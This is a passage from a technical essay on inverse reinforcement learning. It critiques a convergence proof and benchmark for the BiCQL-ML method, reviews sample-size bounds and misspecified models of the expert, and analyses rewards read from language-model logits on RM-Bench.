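Park's convergence proof treats one full round as a function that turns the current θ into a new one. It assumes that the fitted Q-values change by at most L_Q times any change in θ, that the new θ changes by at most L_ML times any change in the Q-values, and that L_ML × L_Q is less than 1. Each round would then be a contraction, like the soft Bellman update, and the algorithm would converge to the same reward from any starting θ.

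The assumption fails in the simplest case, where there is no conservative penalty. The first update finds the soft Q-values of the current reward, and the second recovers that reward from them. The round therefore changes nothing, and two starting points stay the same distance apart. In the tabular case, the two constants are 1/(1 − γ) and up to 1 + γ, so with γ = 0.9 their product can be as high as 19.

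The penalty makes the updates useful, but the assumption still fails when the reward is unrestricted. The change in reward depends only on the policy, which shaping doesn't affect. Two starting rewards that differ by a shaping term therefore receive identical changes in every round, so the difference between them never shrinks. Once one reward fits, every shaped version of it is also a fixed point, whereas a contraction has only one. Park assumes that the demonstrations determine θ "up to symmetry", which would allow for this, but the theorem states that the fixed point is unique.

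Restricting the reward can rule out shaping, as it did in the two-state example, where θ was the only unknown. Contraction is then possible, but Park would still need to prove it for the restricted class of rewards.

A restricted reward may also be misspecified, and then the method no longer maximises the likelihood. Suppose again that the analyst in the two-state example wrongly assumes that action a has a reward of 0 in state 2, and fits only the reward θ for a in state 1. The likelihood is highest at θ = 0.78, but BiCQL-ML stops changing θ when the softmax of Q assigns probability 0.8 to a in state 1, regardless of what happens in state 2. This happens at θ = 0.82 with α = 1, and at θ = 0.84 with a very small α. The errors are small here, but the estimate now depends on α, which has nothing to do with the expert.

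### Soft-optimal or return-optimal

According to the abstract, the expert is soft-optimal for the learned reward. According to the paper's second lemma and second theorem, however, the expert always takes an action with the highest Q-value and has the highest return of any policy. An expert that chooses between two actions with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 can't fit both descriptions.

The mistake is in how the lemma uses the likelihood. Its proof takes the slope of the log-probability of a single recorded action and sets it to zero. The slope is 1 − π for the recorded action and −π for each of the others, so the recorded action would need a probability of 1. No finite Q-values give a softmax probability of 1. The likelihood of a whole log adds up the slopes of all its records. If the expert took a eight times and b twice in the same state, the slope with respect to the Q-value of a is

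8(1 − π(a)) − 2π(a) = 8 − 10π(a)

which is zero when π(a) = 0.8. The correct condition is that the model's probabilities equal the observed ones.

The lemma also covers an expert that takes several actions in the same state, and implies that all of these actions have the same Q-value. A soft-optimal expert would then take each of them equally often, so the expert with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 would have to take each action half the time.

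The error carries over to the theorem on return. In the two-state example, always choosing action a earns 3.25 more from state 1 than the expert's policy does. Shaping can't change that difference, so the theorem is false for every reward that explains this expert.

The claim in the abstract is better supported. When the reward stops changing in the exact version, α(1 − π_new/π_data) must be zero for every state and action, so π_new equals π_data. Since π_new is soft-optimal for the new reward, the policy in the data is soft-optimal for the reward that the algorithm returns. This argument doesn't require a contraction, but it also doesn't establish whether the algorithm reaches a fixed point, or which one.

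It also concerns the policy in the data, which is the expert's policy only if the expert produced the whole log. Park's first update uses all of D, so the penalty measures the likelihood of everyone's actions. Suppose half the visits to state 1 come from the expert, who takes a with probability 0.8, and half from a beginner who picks at random. The frequency of a in the log is 0.65. The fitted log-odds are 0.62 instead of the expert's 1.39, so the expert appears to have less than half its real preference for a. The second update uses only the expert's records, but this doesn't help, because with a table those records determine only which entries of the reward change, not the values they change to.

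A simple repair is to compute the penalty on D_E alone and the squared error on the whole log. The fixed point then has the expert's action probabilities in every state the expert visited. Reddy and colleagues' version of regularised cloning already divides the data this way, computing the cloning loss on the demonstrations and the Bellman error on both the demonstrations and the agent's own experience.

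### When the log contains each state only once

The derivation assumes that the log contains every action in every state. A simulated robot has continuous joint angles and motor commands, so a recorded state usually occurs only once, with a single action.

If the log contains only action a in some state, lowering the Q-values of all the other actions without limit drives the penalty toward zero. The probability of a then approaches 1, and so does π_new/π_data, which means the reward for a hardly changes. The rewards of the other actions don't change either, because the second update never includes them. The reward therefore gains no information about the expert's preference, even though the fitted Q-values contain it. An exact tabular version of BiCQL-ML would return the reward it started with.

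Updating a neural network for one state and action also changes its outputs for similar ones, which doesn't happen with a table. Whatever BiCQL-ML learns about rewards on a robot task must come from this generalisation or from stopping before convergence, and the convergence argument covers neither. The reward for an action the expert wouldn't take is an extrapolation, and an agent that later trains on this reward will favour such actions if the network gives them high rewards.

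With continuous actions, the sum inside the log-sum-exp also becomes an integral. Kumar and colleagues estimate it from ten random actions and ten drawn from the policy they are training, weighted to correct for how they were sampled. They report that the estimate becomes noisy when actions have many dimensions, as for a robotic hand with 24 joints. BiCQL-ML is designed to avoid training a policy, so it can't draw the second set of samples in the same way, and random actions alone are unlikely to include many with high Q-values.

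### The experiments

Park tested BiCQL-ML on four MuJoCo tasks (HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant), using one or ten expert trajectories from the demonstrations used to test GAIL. After learning a reward from them, Park froze it and trained an agent on it with soft actor-critic, the standard algorithm also used in the single-loop experiments. Each experiment used 42 random seeds. Park reports the results as learning curves, which plot the agent's true return against the number of steps it has taken in the simulator.

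The three baselines were behavioural cloning, Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC) and ValueDICE. DAC trains a classifier to separate the expert's behaviour from the learner's, as GAIL does, but reuses the learner's old experience so that it needs fewer simulator steps. ValueDICE, from *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching* (Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson, 2019), trains the learner to visit states and actions as often as the expert does. It learns a function ν that works like a Q-value, and uses the difference between ν and the discounted ν of the next step in place of a reward. As in IQ-Learn, most terms then cancel along a trajectory, so the objective needs only the expert's data and the starting states, with no fresh samples of the learner's behaviour. The learner can improve its policy directly on this objective because ν already acts as a value function.

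With one trajectory, BiCQL-ML did best on three of the four tasks, and ValueDICE was slightly ahead on HalfCheetah. Cloning failed on all four, and DAC was unstable on every task except HalfCheetah. With ten trajectories, ValueDICE came close to the best possible return on HalfCheetah and Hopper, and BiCQL-ML matched or exceeded ValueDICE on all four tasks. Cloning and DAC still scored much lower.

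Cloning did surprisingly well with few demonstrations. Kostrikov and colleagues used GAIL's demonstrations on the same kind of task and found that ten trajectories were enough for cloning to recover the expert's performance. Li, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking ValueDice*, nearly matched the expert by cloning a single complete trajectory. Their clone did well early in training and then got worse, which is a sign of overfitting, but a small penalty on the size of the network's weights prevented this. Their clone also output one action instead of a distribution, because they found that learning a distribution with shared network layers hurt its performance.

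ValueDICE already included a penalty of this general kind, and it did poorly without one. A version of ValueDICE with a discount of 0, which gives future steps no weight, still outperformed the unregularised clone. So ValueDICE's advantage over cloning on these tasks seems to come mostly from regularisation and not from accounting for the consequences of actions.

Li and colleagues also explain why one trajectory can be enough for cloning. In general, a clone's loss can grow with the square of the episode's length, because a small mistake takes it to an unfamiliar state, where it makes further mistakes. But MuJoCo's transitions are almost deterministic and its episodes start from nearly the same position, so a clone that copies a complete trajectory accurately stays close to it, and the loss grows only in proportion to the length. Cloning loses this advantage if the demonstrations include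 only every twentieth step. ValueDICE also failed in that case, while DAC still worked.

A weak cloned policy is therefore a poor baseline on these tasks, and Park's cloning results probably reflect the implementation more than the method. The same doubt applies to the very low cloning scores in the single-loop experiments, such as 20 on Hopper. DAC also did worse in Park's tests than one would expect from the earlier papers.

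Cloning was also at a disadvantage because it never uses the simulator. BiCQL-ML learns its reward offline, but the agent that produced its scores learned by trial and error in the environment. That is a legitimate test of a reward, but it doesn't show that the method works when no one can try out a policy, which is the main reason for learning offline. A fairer comparison would be with an agent that has the same simulator access and a simpler reward. Reddy and colleagues give an agent a reward of 1 for each demonstrated step and 0 for everything else, with no reward learning, and report results competitive with GAIL on several tasks, including HalfCheetah and Humanoid.

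According to the abstract, BiCQL-ML improves on existing offline inverse reinforcement learning methods in both reward recovery and policy performance, but none of the three baselines is such a method. Cloning and ValueDICE produce no explicit reward, and DAC trains its classifier while the agent interacts with the environment. The obvious comparison would have been the offline maximum-likelihood method of Zeng and colleagues, which Park cites. It has the same goal and includes a learned transition model.

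There is also little evidence about reward recovery. Park measures the agent's return, how quickly it reaches 90% of the expert's performance, and how many simulator steps it uses, but not how closely the learned reward matches the true one. A high return doesn't show that the true reward was recovered, because different rewards can lead to the same behaviour. On Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, for example, an episode normally ends when the robot falls, so even a constant positive reward encourages an agent to stay upright. Training an agent on the frozen reward in an altered environment, as Diwan and colleagues did with wind and Mars gravity, would be a much better test of whether BiCQL-ML has learned what the expert was pursuing.

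## Checking the sample size and the model of the expert

A learned reward can give bad forecasts even when the analyst has chosen correctly among equivalent rewards. The log may be too short, or the model of how the expert chooses may be wrong. More data fixes only the first problem, so it helps to know how much error to expect from a log of a given size.

### How many demonstrations are enough

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour answer this for min-max inverse reinforcement learning when the reward is a weighted sum of d features. Let θ* be the weights that unlimited data would give, and θ̂ the weights estimated from n independent trajectories.

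The data enter the min-max loss only through the expert's average feature totals. An error Δ in these totals adds a linear term to the loss, which leaves its curvature unchanged. With a single weight and curvature H at the minimum, this error shifts the estimated weight by about Δ/H and raises the true loss above its minimum by about Δ²/(2H). Since Δ² shrinks as 1/n, where n is the sample size, so do the squared error in the weight and the excess loss.

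With several weights, H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The *curvature condition* is that the loss curves upward in every direction, which fails when some combination of features is a shaping term. If the condition holds at one θ, it holds at all of them. The *effective dimension* is

d* = trace(Σ H⁻¹)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the feature totals across the expert's trajectories. With one weight, d* is just the variance of the feature total divided by the curvature. Up to constants and a logarithmic factor, the following bounds hold with high probability once n is large enough:

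(θ̂ − θ*)ᵀ H (θ̂ − θ*) ≲ d*/n

D(expert, fitted) − D(expert, best) ≲ d*/(λn)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between distributions of whole trajectories, and "best" is the soft-optimal policy for θ*. Earlier results gave a rate of 1/√n. Cutting the excess divergence to a tenth takes ten times as many trajectories at the new rate and a hundred times as many at the old one. The number of trajectories that is "large enough" rises as the temperature falls or the loss gets flatter.

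The first bound scales each error by its effect on behaviour. It can therefore hold even when a weight that hardly affects what the expert does is far off.

If transitions are deterministic and some θ reproduces the expert exactly, then d* = λd and the average excess divergence approaches d/(2n). With ten features and 100 trajectories, this is 0.05. At that divergence, the fitted model's probability for any event in a trajectory is off by at most 0.16. The largest application that Rawat and Rust know of fitted 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips. The same formula gives 1.6 for that application, which is far too large for the theory to be informative, so such a model must depend heavily on structure and regularisation.

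In the two-state example, suppose each record starts in state 1 and ends with probability 0.1 after every step, so it averages ten choices. The analyst fits only θ, the reward for action a in state 1. The curvature is 5.36, so the standard error of a maximum-likelihood estimate from n records is about 1/√(5.36n), or 0.043 with 100 records. An error of that size moves the forecast of 0.49 after the swap in state 1 by only about 0.006. Anchoring the wrong action changed the same forecast to 0.88, so for a reward this simple, sampling error soon stops being the main concern.

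The min-max estimate is worse here because the length of each record is random and the min-max loss doesn't correct for that randomness. The effective dimension is 6.6 instead of 1, and the standard error with 100 records is 0.11.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove a lower bound. For any θ₀ where the curvature condition holds, any estimation method, and large enough n, some expert arbitrarily close to θ₀ makes the squared error at least cλd/n with probability at least one half. No method can therefore make the squared error shrink faster than 1/n, even if θ is roughly known in advance. The constant c in the proof is only about 0.00014, so the bound is useful for the rate but not for planning a study. The lower bound matches the upper bound only when transitions are deterministic and the reward class contains an exact fit.

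Cloning can achieve the same rate for policies whose log-probabilities depend on d features, according to a result by Foster and colleagues that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour cite. It therefore takes fewer samples to learn whichever is simpler to describe, the reward or the policy. A taxi driver's reward might need five weights while the routes it produces need thousands, but a driver with a simple habit could be easier to clone.

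### What the error bars assume

Two other lines of work drop the assumption of a few known features. In December 2025, Belomestny and colleagues bounded the error in estimating their least-squares reward. Their estimator first fits the policy by penalised maximum likelihood and then computes the reward from it. The analyst must know the discount and the temperature. The data must come from one long Markov chain in its long-run state, so consecutive records needn't be independent. When the transitions are unknown, a second version of the estimator approximates their effect with a finite set of basis functions, which adds further error. More data bring the estimate closer to the least-squares reward, which may differ from the expert's reward.

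Van der Laan and colleagues construct confidence intervals for returns computed from an estimated policy. A flexible estimate, such as a neural network, usually has a bias that shrinks more slowly than 1/√n, and this bias carries over to the return. They estimate the leading part of the bias from the data and remove it, after which the usual interval of about two standard errors is valid in large samples. Their method requires a soft-optimal expert, a known discount, independent trajectories, transitions that don't change over time, and action probabilities above some positive floor.

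The floor matters because the method works with log-probabilities. If an expert takes an action once in a thousand visits on average, a record of a thousand visits has a 37% chance of not containing it. The action's observed frequency is then zero, and the logarithm of zero is undefined.

An interval for the reward itself also requires a correct normalisation, such as an anchor. The intervals don't account for the possibility that one of these assumptions is false.

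### When no reward in the class fits

The 1/n bound on divergence also applies to a misspecified model. The excess divergence over that of the best available policy still goes to zero as n grows, but that policy's divergence from the expert remains.

The analyst from earlier wrongly believes that action a has a reward of 0 in state 2, when the true value is −0.825. The best fit is θ = 0.78, and its divergence from the expert is 0.082 per record, which looks small next to the 0.82 that θ = 0 gives under the correct model. But after the swap, the fitted reward predicts a in state 1 with probability 0.60 instead of 0.49, and no amount of data from the old environment will correct this error.

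The fit goes wrong because the likelihood gives more weight to prediction accuracy in the states the expert visits often. The analyst's mistake concerns state 2, but the only adjustable number is a reward in state 1. Raising that number compensates for the mistake as well as possible under the old transitions. The expert spends three quarters of its discounted time in state 1, so the fit stays close there and most of the error falls in state 2. In a different environment, the expert visits each state more or less often, so the compensation no longer works.

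A wrong model of the expert can also fit its behavior exactly. Suppose the expert has the rewards of the two-state example but is Boltzmann-rational, so it plans as if its later choices will be perfect. It takes a with probability 0.86 in state 1 and 0.60 in state 2. An analyst who assumes soft-optimality and correctly anchors b at 0 can reproduce both probabilities exactly with rewards of 0.88 and −0.51, although the true values are 0.562 and −0.825. With unrestricted rewards, an exact fit always exists, because the reward log π makes the policy π soft-optimal.

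### Which mistakes the model tolerates

Skalse and Abate ask how wrong a model of the expert can be before it leads to a wrong reward. The answer depends on when two rewards count as the same. Their stricter definition requires the two rewards to give the same ranking of all policies by return, while the looser one requires only that they have the same optimal policies.

The soft-optimal model is robust, in the strict sense, only to a wrong temperature. A wrong temperature just rescales the recovered rewards and leaves their ranking unchanged, provided all the rewards are free to rescale together. If the analyst has fixed one of them at −0.825, the others can't keep the right proportion to it.

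In the looser sense, the model tolerates some further errors, but Skalse and Abate found no intuitive way to describe them. The Boltzmann-rational model's tolerance in this sense is easier to describe, as it covers any expert who gives every action some probability and takes the best action most often. A soft-optimal expert may not meet this condition, because it sometimes prefers a slightly worse action that leads to more entropy.

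Neither sense allows any error in the discount. Suppose the expert's discount is 0.9 and the analyst assumes 0.89. In the analyst's model, adding Φ(s) − 0.89 E[Φ(s′)] to the reward changes nothing. For the expert, the same addition is a harmless shaping term plus 0.01 E[Φ(s′)]. The analyst's data can't rule out a Φ that is 1,000 in state 2 and 0 in state 1. With that Φ, the extra term is a reward of 10 for every move to state 2, which outweighs true rewards smaller than 1.

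The result for transitions is similar, and its proof uses rewards that may depend on the next state. Suppose the analyst believes an attempted lane change succeeds with probability 0.70, when the true probability is 0.71. A bonus of 300 for success and a penalty of 700 for failure average to zero in the analyst's model, but they actually add 10 to the expected value of every attempt.

Skalse and Abate also measure the damage with a distance between rewards that ignores shaping and scale. It runs from 0, for rewards that rank policies identically, to 1. Skalse and Abate can't guarantee a distance below 0.5, which they call very large, when there is any error in the discount or the transitions, however small.

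These are worst cases over every possible reward, and a correct anchor removes most of the risk. With the reward for b fixed at 0 in the two-state example, the recovered rewards for a are 1.386 − 0.916γ in state 1 and −0.916γ in state 2. Assuming a discount of 0.89 instead of 0.9 changes each of them by less than 0.01. I therefore read the theorems more as a warning against unrestricted rewards than as evidence that a slightly wrong discount invalidates every study.

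In a related theorem, Skalse and Abate prove that a small error in the observed policy can produce a large error in the recovered reward, for any model in which the policy varies continuously with the reward. The proof relies on rewards close to zero. For example, an expert who chooses a with probability 0.51 and one who chooses it with probability 0.49 act almost identically but have opposite preferences. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that rewards this small are unlikely and that an analyst could exclude them by setting a minimum size.

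### How people depart from the model

Economists who fit these models usually assume *rational expectations*, which means that people's beliefs about the outcomes of their actions match the true probabilities. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption. Suppose a driver thinks that a lane change succeeds 40% of the time, when the true rate is 70%. The log-odds of attempting one are −0.5 + 0.9pD, where p is the believed chance of success and D is how much more the fast lane is worth to the driver than the slow lane. An analyst who uses p = 0.7 will infer a D only 57% as large as the driver's, because the analyst mistakes the driver's pessimism about reaching the fast lane for a weaker preference for it.

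If the reward is known instead, we can recover the expert's beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Anderson and colleagues of professional tennis servers, who choose a direction for each serve. We can reasonably assume that a server's reward is 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, though few other experts have such an obvious reward. Given that reward and some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, the servers' choices identify how they think each direction affects their chances of winning.

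People also depart from the model in how they weigh time and risk. Skalse and Abate cite a large behavioural literature which finds that people discount hyperbolically, meaning they are most impatient over short delays, and that they are often sensitive to risk. They also cite an empirical study by Chan and colleagues, in which wrong behavioural models caused large errors in the inferred reward and more accurate models reduced them.

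Limited attention causes a different problem. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, imagine someone teaching a robot to carry coffee across a cluttered table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright and passes a laptop at varying distances. The robot can't tell whether the person doesn't mind being near the laptop or simply wasn't attending to it. In their model, the probability of a trajectory is proportional to

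exp(Σ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ)

where φᵢ is the total of feature i, θᵢ its weight and βᵢ the attention it receives. The demonstrations depend only on the product βᵢθᵢ, so a feature that someone ignores looks the same as one that doesn't matter. A single temperature for all features hides this, because it treats every low product as a low weight.

Merker and colleagues use the spread of each feature across demonstrations to flag features the person may have neglected. They simulate policies that do and don't pursue a feature, and compare how much it varies in each case with how much it varies in the person's demonstrations. The robot then tells the person which features it is unsure about and asks for new demonstrations that take them into account. In a simulated tabletop task and a study with a real robot arm, these targeted requests recovered the reward better than random ones did. But a wide spread can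 also mean that the person really is indifferent to the feature. And if the laptop always stands at the far edge of the table, its distance may hardly vary whether or not anyone attends to it.

Demonstrators who know that someone is learning from them also behave differently. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026; first appeared in 2016) reports two online experiments with 60 participants each. In the first, people moved to one of three goals on a grid. Some only had to reach the goal, while others earned a bonus if a partner could work out the right goal from their path. For two of the goals, the experimenters counted how often people approached in a way that ruled out the alternatives. People who were showing the goal to a partner did so on 1.82 of three trials on average, compared with 1.05 for those who only had to reach it.

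In the second experiment, coloured tiles were either safe or cost points. People doing the task took efficient routes, while people showing it made detours across safe colours, stayed on them when plain tiles were available, and looped back and forth between them. Someone who cared only about points would not do this, so these demonstrations violate the usual model more than the efficient ones. Yet a standard maximum-likelihood algorithm recovered the tile rewards more accurately from the showing group.

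The detours helped because they included choices that never come up on an efficient route. A direct path to the goal may avoid both the safe orange tiles and the dangerous purple ones, in which case a learner can infer little about either. The benefit may not carry over to other tasks, because a learner that assumes soft-optimality would treat looping between two safe tiles as evidence that they have positive reward, even though their true reward was zero.

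### Learning the behaviour model from known rewards

We could learn how people's behaviour relates to their goals instead of assuming it, but observing their behaviour isn't enough, because someone who maximises a reward acts exactly like someone who minimises the negative of that reward. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that preferring simple explanations doesn't solve this problem in general.

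Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, get the missing information from tasks whose rewards are known. For each training task, they have some trajectories and a separate set of states labelled with their rewards. One network condenses the trajectories into a short code for the task, and another uses the code to predict the reward of any state. They train both together to minimise the squared error. The networks can then infer a reward from a new person's trajectories without any model of how people plan. The trajectories needn't be attempts at the task and could instead be gestures towards the goal.

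With unlimited training data, the method provably makes the best possible use of the observed behaviour. It came close to the maximum score on an earlier benchmark of flawed demonstrators and also worked on simulated robot tasks with arbitrarily poor demonstrations.

The guarantee requires new behaviour to come from the same distribution as the training behaviour. If a network is trained on people moving blocks in a laboratory, the guarantee does not cover surgeons, or the same people when they are tired. The training tasks also need known rewards, but physicians' rewards are what a health economist is trying to learn. An experimenter could pay physicians for points in a game, but their habits may be different on the ward.

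The ambiguity from shaping also remains. When two rewards explain the behaviour equally well, training on squared error returns their average, weighted by how common each was in the training tasks. The choice of training tasks therefore determines which reward is returned, as an anchor does elsewhere.

### Tests on a fitted reward

The simplest test is to compare the fitted policy with a clone on held-out data. The analyst should hold out whole trajectories, because neighbouring steps are similar, and regularise the clone, because a poorly trained one is too easy to beat.

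In the two-state example, a clone trained on n records estimates two probabilities, so its expected divergence from the expert is about 1/n per record. A correct model with one unknown reward has about half that divergence. The misspecified model, which has the wrong value for a in state 2, has a divergence of about 0.082 + 0.56/n. With five records, it predicts about as well as the clone. With 100, its divergence is 0.088, compared with 0.010 for the clone. A reward model that predicts better than the clone on small samples but worse on large ones is probably misspecified, and repeating the comparison on growing portions of the log can reveal this pattern. Detecting a gap of 0.08 takes roughly 100 held-out records.

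This test can only expose a restricted reward, since an unrestricted one always matches the clone.

The analyst can also refit the reward with different values of γ and λ. The next table shows the results of varying γ in the two-state example, with b anchored at 0 and the expert's probabilities known exactly.

| Assumed discount | Reward for a in state 1 | Reward for a in state 2 | Predicted probability of a in state 1 after the swap |
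| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.93 | −0.46 | 0.64 |
| 0.8 | 0.65 | −0.73 | 0.53 |
| 0.9 | 0.56 | −0.82 | 0.49 |
| 0.99 | 0.48 | −0.91 | 0.45 |

Every row fits the expert perfectly, so they all have the same likelihood. The last column measures how much the forecast depends on the discount the analyst assumed. Here it hardly matters whether the discount is 0.9 or 0.99, but 0.5 would change the conclusion. An analyst who knew independently that a is worth −0.825 in state 2 could reject every row except 0.9.

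Varying λ is informative only if some nonzero reward has a known size, such as the price of an engine. Otherwise, the unknown rewards can rescale with λ and fit the data equally well. If the analyst fixes the reward of −0.825 and assumes λ = 2, the best θ is 1.33 and the divergence from the expert is about 0.02 per record. With 100 records, this lowers the log-likelihood by about 2, just enough for a standard test to reject λ = 2 in favour of λ = 1.

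The most demanding test is to predict behaviour under changed transitions and then observe it. The analyst freezes the reward, records the forecast and waits for a change such as a road closure or a new tax. After the swap, a clone predicts 0.80, the misspecified reward 0.60 and the true reward 0.49. About ten choices in state 1 are enough to rule out the clone, but it takes about 70 to distinguish the misspecified reward from the true one.

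Some changes make a poor test because the predicted response to them is the same under all the equivalent rewards. Rawat and Rust cite work by Kalouptsidi and colleagues showing that important classes of such changes exist. Before the test, the analyst should therefore compute forecasts under several equivalent rewards and look for a change for which the forecasts differ. If only the forecast for that change matters in practice, the size of the difference is also a fair measure of the forecast's uncertainty.

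A forecast can fail even when the reward is right. A driver who hasn't yet heard about the roadworks will keep acting on the old transitions, so the analyst should give the expert time to learn the new ones before treating a failed forecast as evidence against the reward.

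## Reading a reward out of a language model

When the expert's recorded behavior is written text, the analyst doesn't have to estimate how the environment responds, because adding a word to the text has only one possible result. A *language model* is a neural network that predicts the next *token*, a word or part of a word, from the text so far. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes text generation as a Markov decision process. The state is the prompt plus every token written so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is the same text with that token added.

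A reward for text has to generalise to states that no log contains, because there are so many possible states. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*), so two tokens can turn one prompt into about 16 billion different states. There is also no obvious reward to start from. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) points out that text generation has no external verifier comparable to winning a game.

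### Logits as soft Q-values

Language models learn by *next-token prediction*, which makes the tokens of the training text as probable as possible. This is behavioural cloning, with the authors of the text as the expert. The network gives each possible next token a score, its *logit* f(s, a), and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. A soft-optimal expert's probabilities are a softmax of its soft Q-values, so we can read the logits as soft Q-values and apply the inverse soft Bellman operator. With no discount and a temperature of 1, this gives

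r(s, a) = f(s, a) − V(s′), with V(s′) = log Σ exp(f(s′, a′))

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) call this the *endogenous reward* in *Generalist Reward Models*. They derive it from IQ-Learn's objective with the penalty on the reward removed. That simplified objective is the log-likelihood that next-token prediction already maximises, so anyone with access to a model's logits can compute the reward without further training.

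Suppose a user asks a language model for the capital of Australia, and the model can write "Canberra" or "Sydney", followed by a full stop or an exclamation mark. The logits are 2 for "Canberra" and 1 for "Sydney". After "Canberra", they are 3 for the full stop and 1 for the exclamation mark. After "Sydney", both are 0. The text ends after the punctuation mark, so the value there is 0.

| Response | Reward, first token | Reward, second token | Total | Log-probability |
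| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Canberra. | −1.13 | 3 | 1.87 | −0.44 |
| Canberra! | −1.13 | 1 | −0.13 | −2.44 |
| Sydney. | 0.31 | 0 | 0.31 | −2.01 |
| Sydney! | 0.31 | 0 | 0.31 | −2.01 |

Each total exceeds the log-probability by 2.31, which is the soft value of the prompt. This always happens, because the reward for a token equals log π(a | s) + V(s) − V(s′), and the soft values cancel along the response. What remains is

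total reward = log π(response | prompt) + V(prompt)

The last term is the same for every response to a given prompt, so ranking those responses by total endogenous reward is the same as ranking them by how likely the model is to write them.

The split of the total reward between tokens is partly arbitrary, so the rewards of individual tokens are less informative than they seem. In the table, "Sydney" has a higher reward than "Canberra", although the model writes "Canberra" 73% of the time. Adding 5 to both logits after "Sydney" would lower the reward for "Sydney" to −4.69 and raise the reward for each punctuation mark after it to 5. The model's predictions would stay the same, so next-token prediction wouldn't penalise the shift. Shaping leaves this freedom in any reward, but the freedom does less harm here than in the two-state example because the transitions of text never change, and the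 totals are unaffected.

*LC-ERD* (2026), a later method for training models to reason, relies on the claim that the endogenous reward is the unique minimum-norm reward that fits the data. The example contradicts this for ordinary logits, because lowering both logits after "Canberra" by 1.7 leaves every probability unchanged but reduces the sum of the squared rewards from 11.4 to 2.6.

### What the theorems assume

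Li and colleagues prove two results about how close the endogenous reward comes to the true one. Both assume that the expert is soft-optimal for the true reward. Let T be the number of tokens in a response and ε the largest difference, over all states and tokens, between the model's log-probability and the expert's.

The first result bounds the error in predicting which of two responses a person prefers. It assumes the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which the probability of preferring one response is 1/(1 + exp(−d)), where d is its total reward minus the other's. The preference probability computed from the endogenous reward is then wrong by at most λTε/2. For λ = 1 and a response of T = 500 tokens, the bound is informative only if ε is below 0.004. Few models could meet that condition, since ε includes tokens that the expert almost never writes.

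The assumption that the expert is soft-optimal matters more. No text could refute it, because the reward is unrestricted, but that reward may not match what readers value. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 99% of the time, in a million equally likely phrasings, and writes one fixed refusal the other 1% of the time. Each correct phrasing has a log-probability of −13.8 and the refusal has −4.6, so the refusal gets the highest reward. This is the earlier problem of near-copies among the actions, and it is severe in language because most good answers have many paraphrases.

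The second result compares the original model with a policy trained on the endogenous reward. If the true reward per token is between 0 and 1, the original model's return is at most a multiple of T²ε below the expert's, and the trained policy's return is at most 2λTε below it. Li and colleagues conclude that training removes the compounding errors of imitation.

Both results are upper bounds, and a lower upper bound doesn't prove a higher return. Zeng and colleagues cite work showing that minimising the cloning loss exactly gives guarantees that don't deteriorate over long horizons. The two bounds also concern different kinds of policy, since the original model is soft-optimal for the endogenous reward, while the trained policy in the theorem maximises return with no entropy term. If we judge the original model by return plus λ times entropy, which is what the expert is supposed to maximise,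 its shortfall is λ times a Kullback–Leibler divergence of at most Tε. The original model therefore also has a bound linear in T, without further training.

### The benchmark results

Li and colleagues tested the reward on RM-Bench, a collection of prompts with a better and a worse response to each. They computed the reward from the logits of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and compared it with trained reward models and with methods that prompt the same Qwen model to judge the responses. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each method chose the better response, so guessing would score 50.

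| Method | Chat | Maths | Code | Safety | Hard pairs | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Endogenous reward | 84.7 | 56.7 | 53.2 | 91.2 | 49.4 | 70.2 |
| Skywork reward model, 8B | 69.5 | 60.6 | 54.5 | 95.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| Nemotron reward model, 340B | 71.2 | 59.8 | 59.4 | 87.5 | 56.1 | 69.5 |
| Asking whether a response is good | 60.1 | 58.5 | 36.8 | 86.4 | 57.8 | 64.6 |
| Asking which response is better | 55.1 | 50.8 | 50.6 | 80.4 | 51.7 | 61.4 |

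The high average comes mostly from chat and safety. On maths and code, the endogenous reward did worse than both trained reward models. The Instruct model is also an awkward choice for testing what next-token prediction alone provides, because its developers had already trained it on preferences.

The same reward also depends on the system prompt. With prompts for academic, business, literary or entertainment writing, it predicted preferences in each field best when the prompt matched the field. For academic preferences, accuracy was 77% with the academic prompt and 32% with the literary one. We would expect this from conditional probabilities, since a prompt that asks for literary writing makes literary text more likely.

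The scores in these tests were weighted sums of the token rewards, with less weight on later tokens. On RM-Bench, Li and colleagues multiplied each token's reward by 0.93 once for every token before it, with a minimum weight of 0.03. In their training experiment the factor was 0.95 with no minimum, which puts 95% of the weight in a long response on its first 60 tokens. They weight earlier tokens more because those tokens influence later ones. The weighting also reduces the bias of an unweighted sum against long responses, which arises because every extra token lowers the log-probability.

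Once the weights differ, the soft values no longer cancel. With a factor γ and no minimum weight, the score is

Σ γᵗ log π(a_t | s_t) + V(s₀) − (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ⁻¹ V(s_t)

where the second sum starts at t = 1. Adding 5 to both logits after "Sydney" now lowers the score of each Sydney response by 0.25, although the model is no more or less likely to write it. The benchmark therefore measured a mixture of log-probability and the level of the logits. Without a comparison against the plain total, it is hard to say which of them produced the good results.

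### Where a gain from training can come from

The model is already the soft-optimal policy for its endogenous reward at the same temperature, so exact training with the original entropy bonus would not change it. Li and colleagues argue similarly that a second round of training is pointless, because the first round's policy is already optimal for its own reward. With the entropy bonus included, the argument applies to the first round too.

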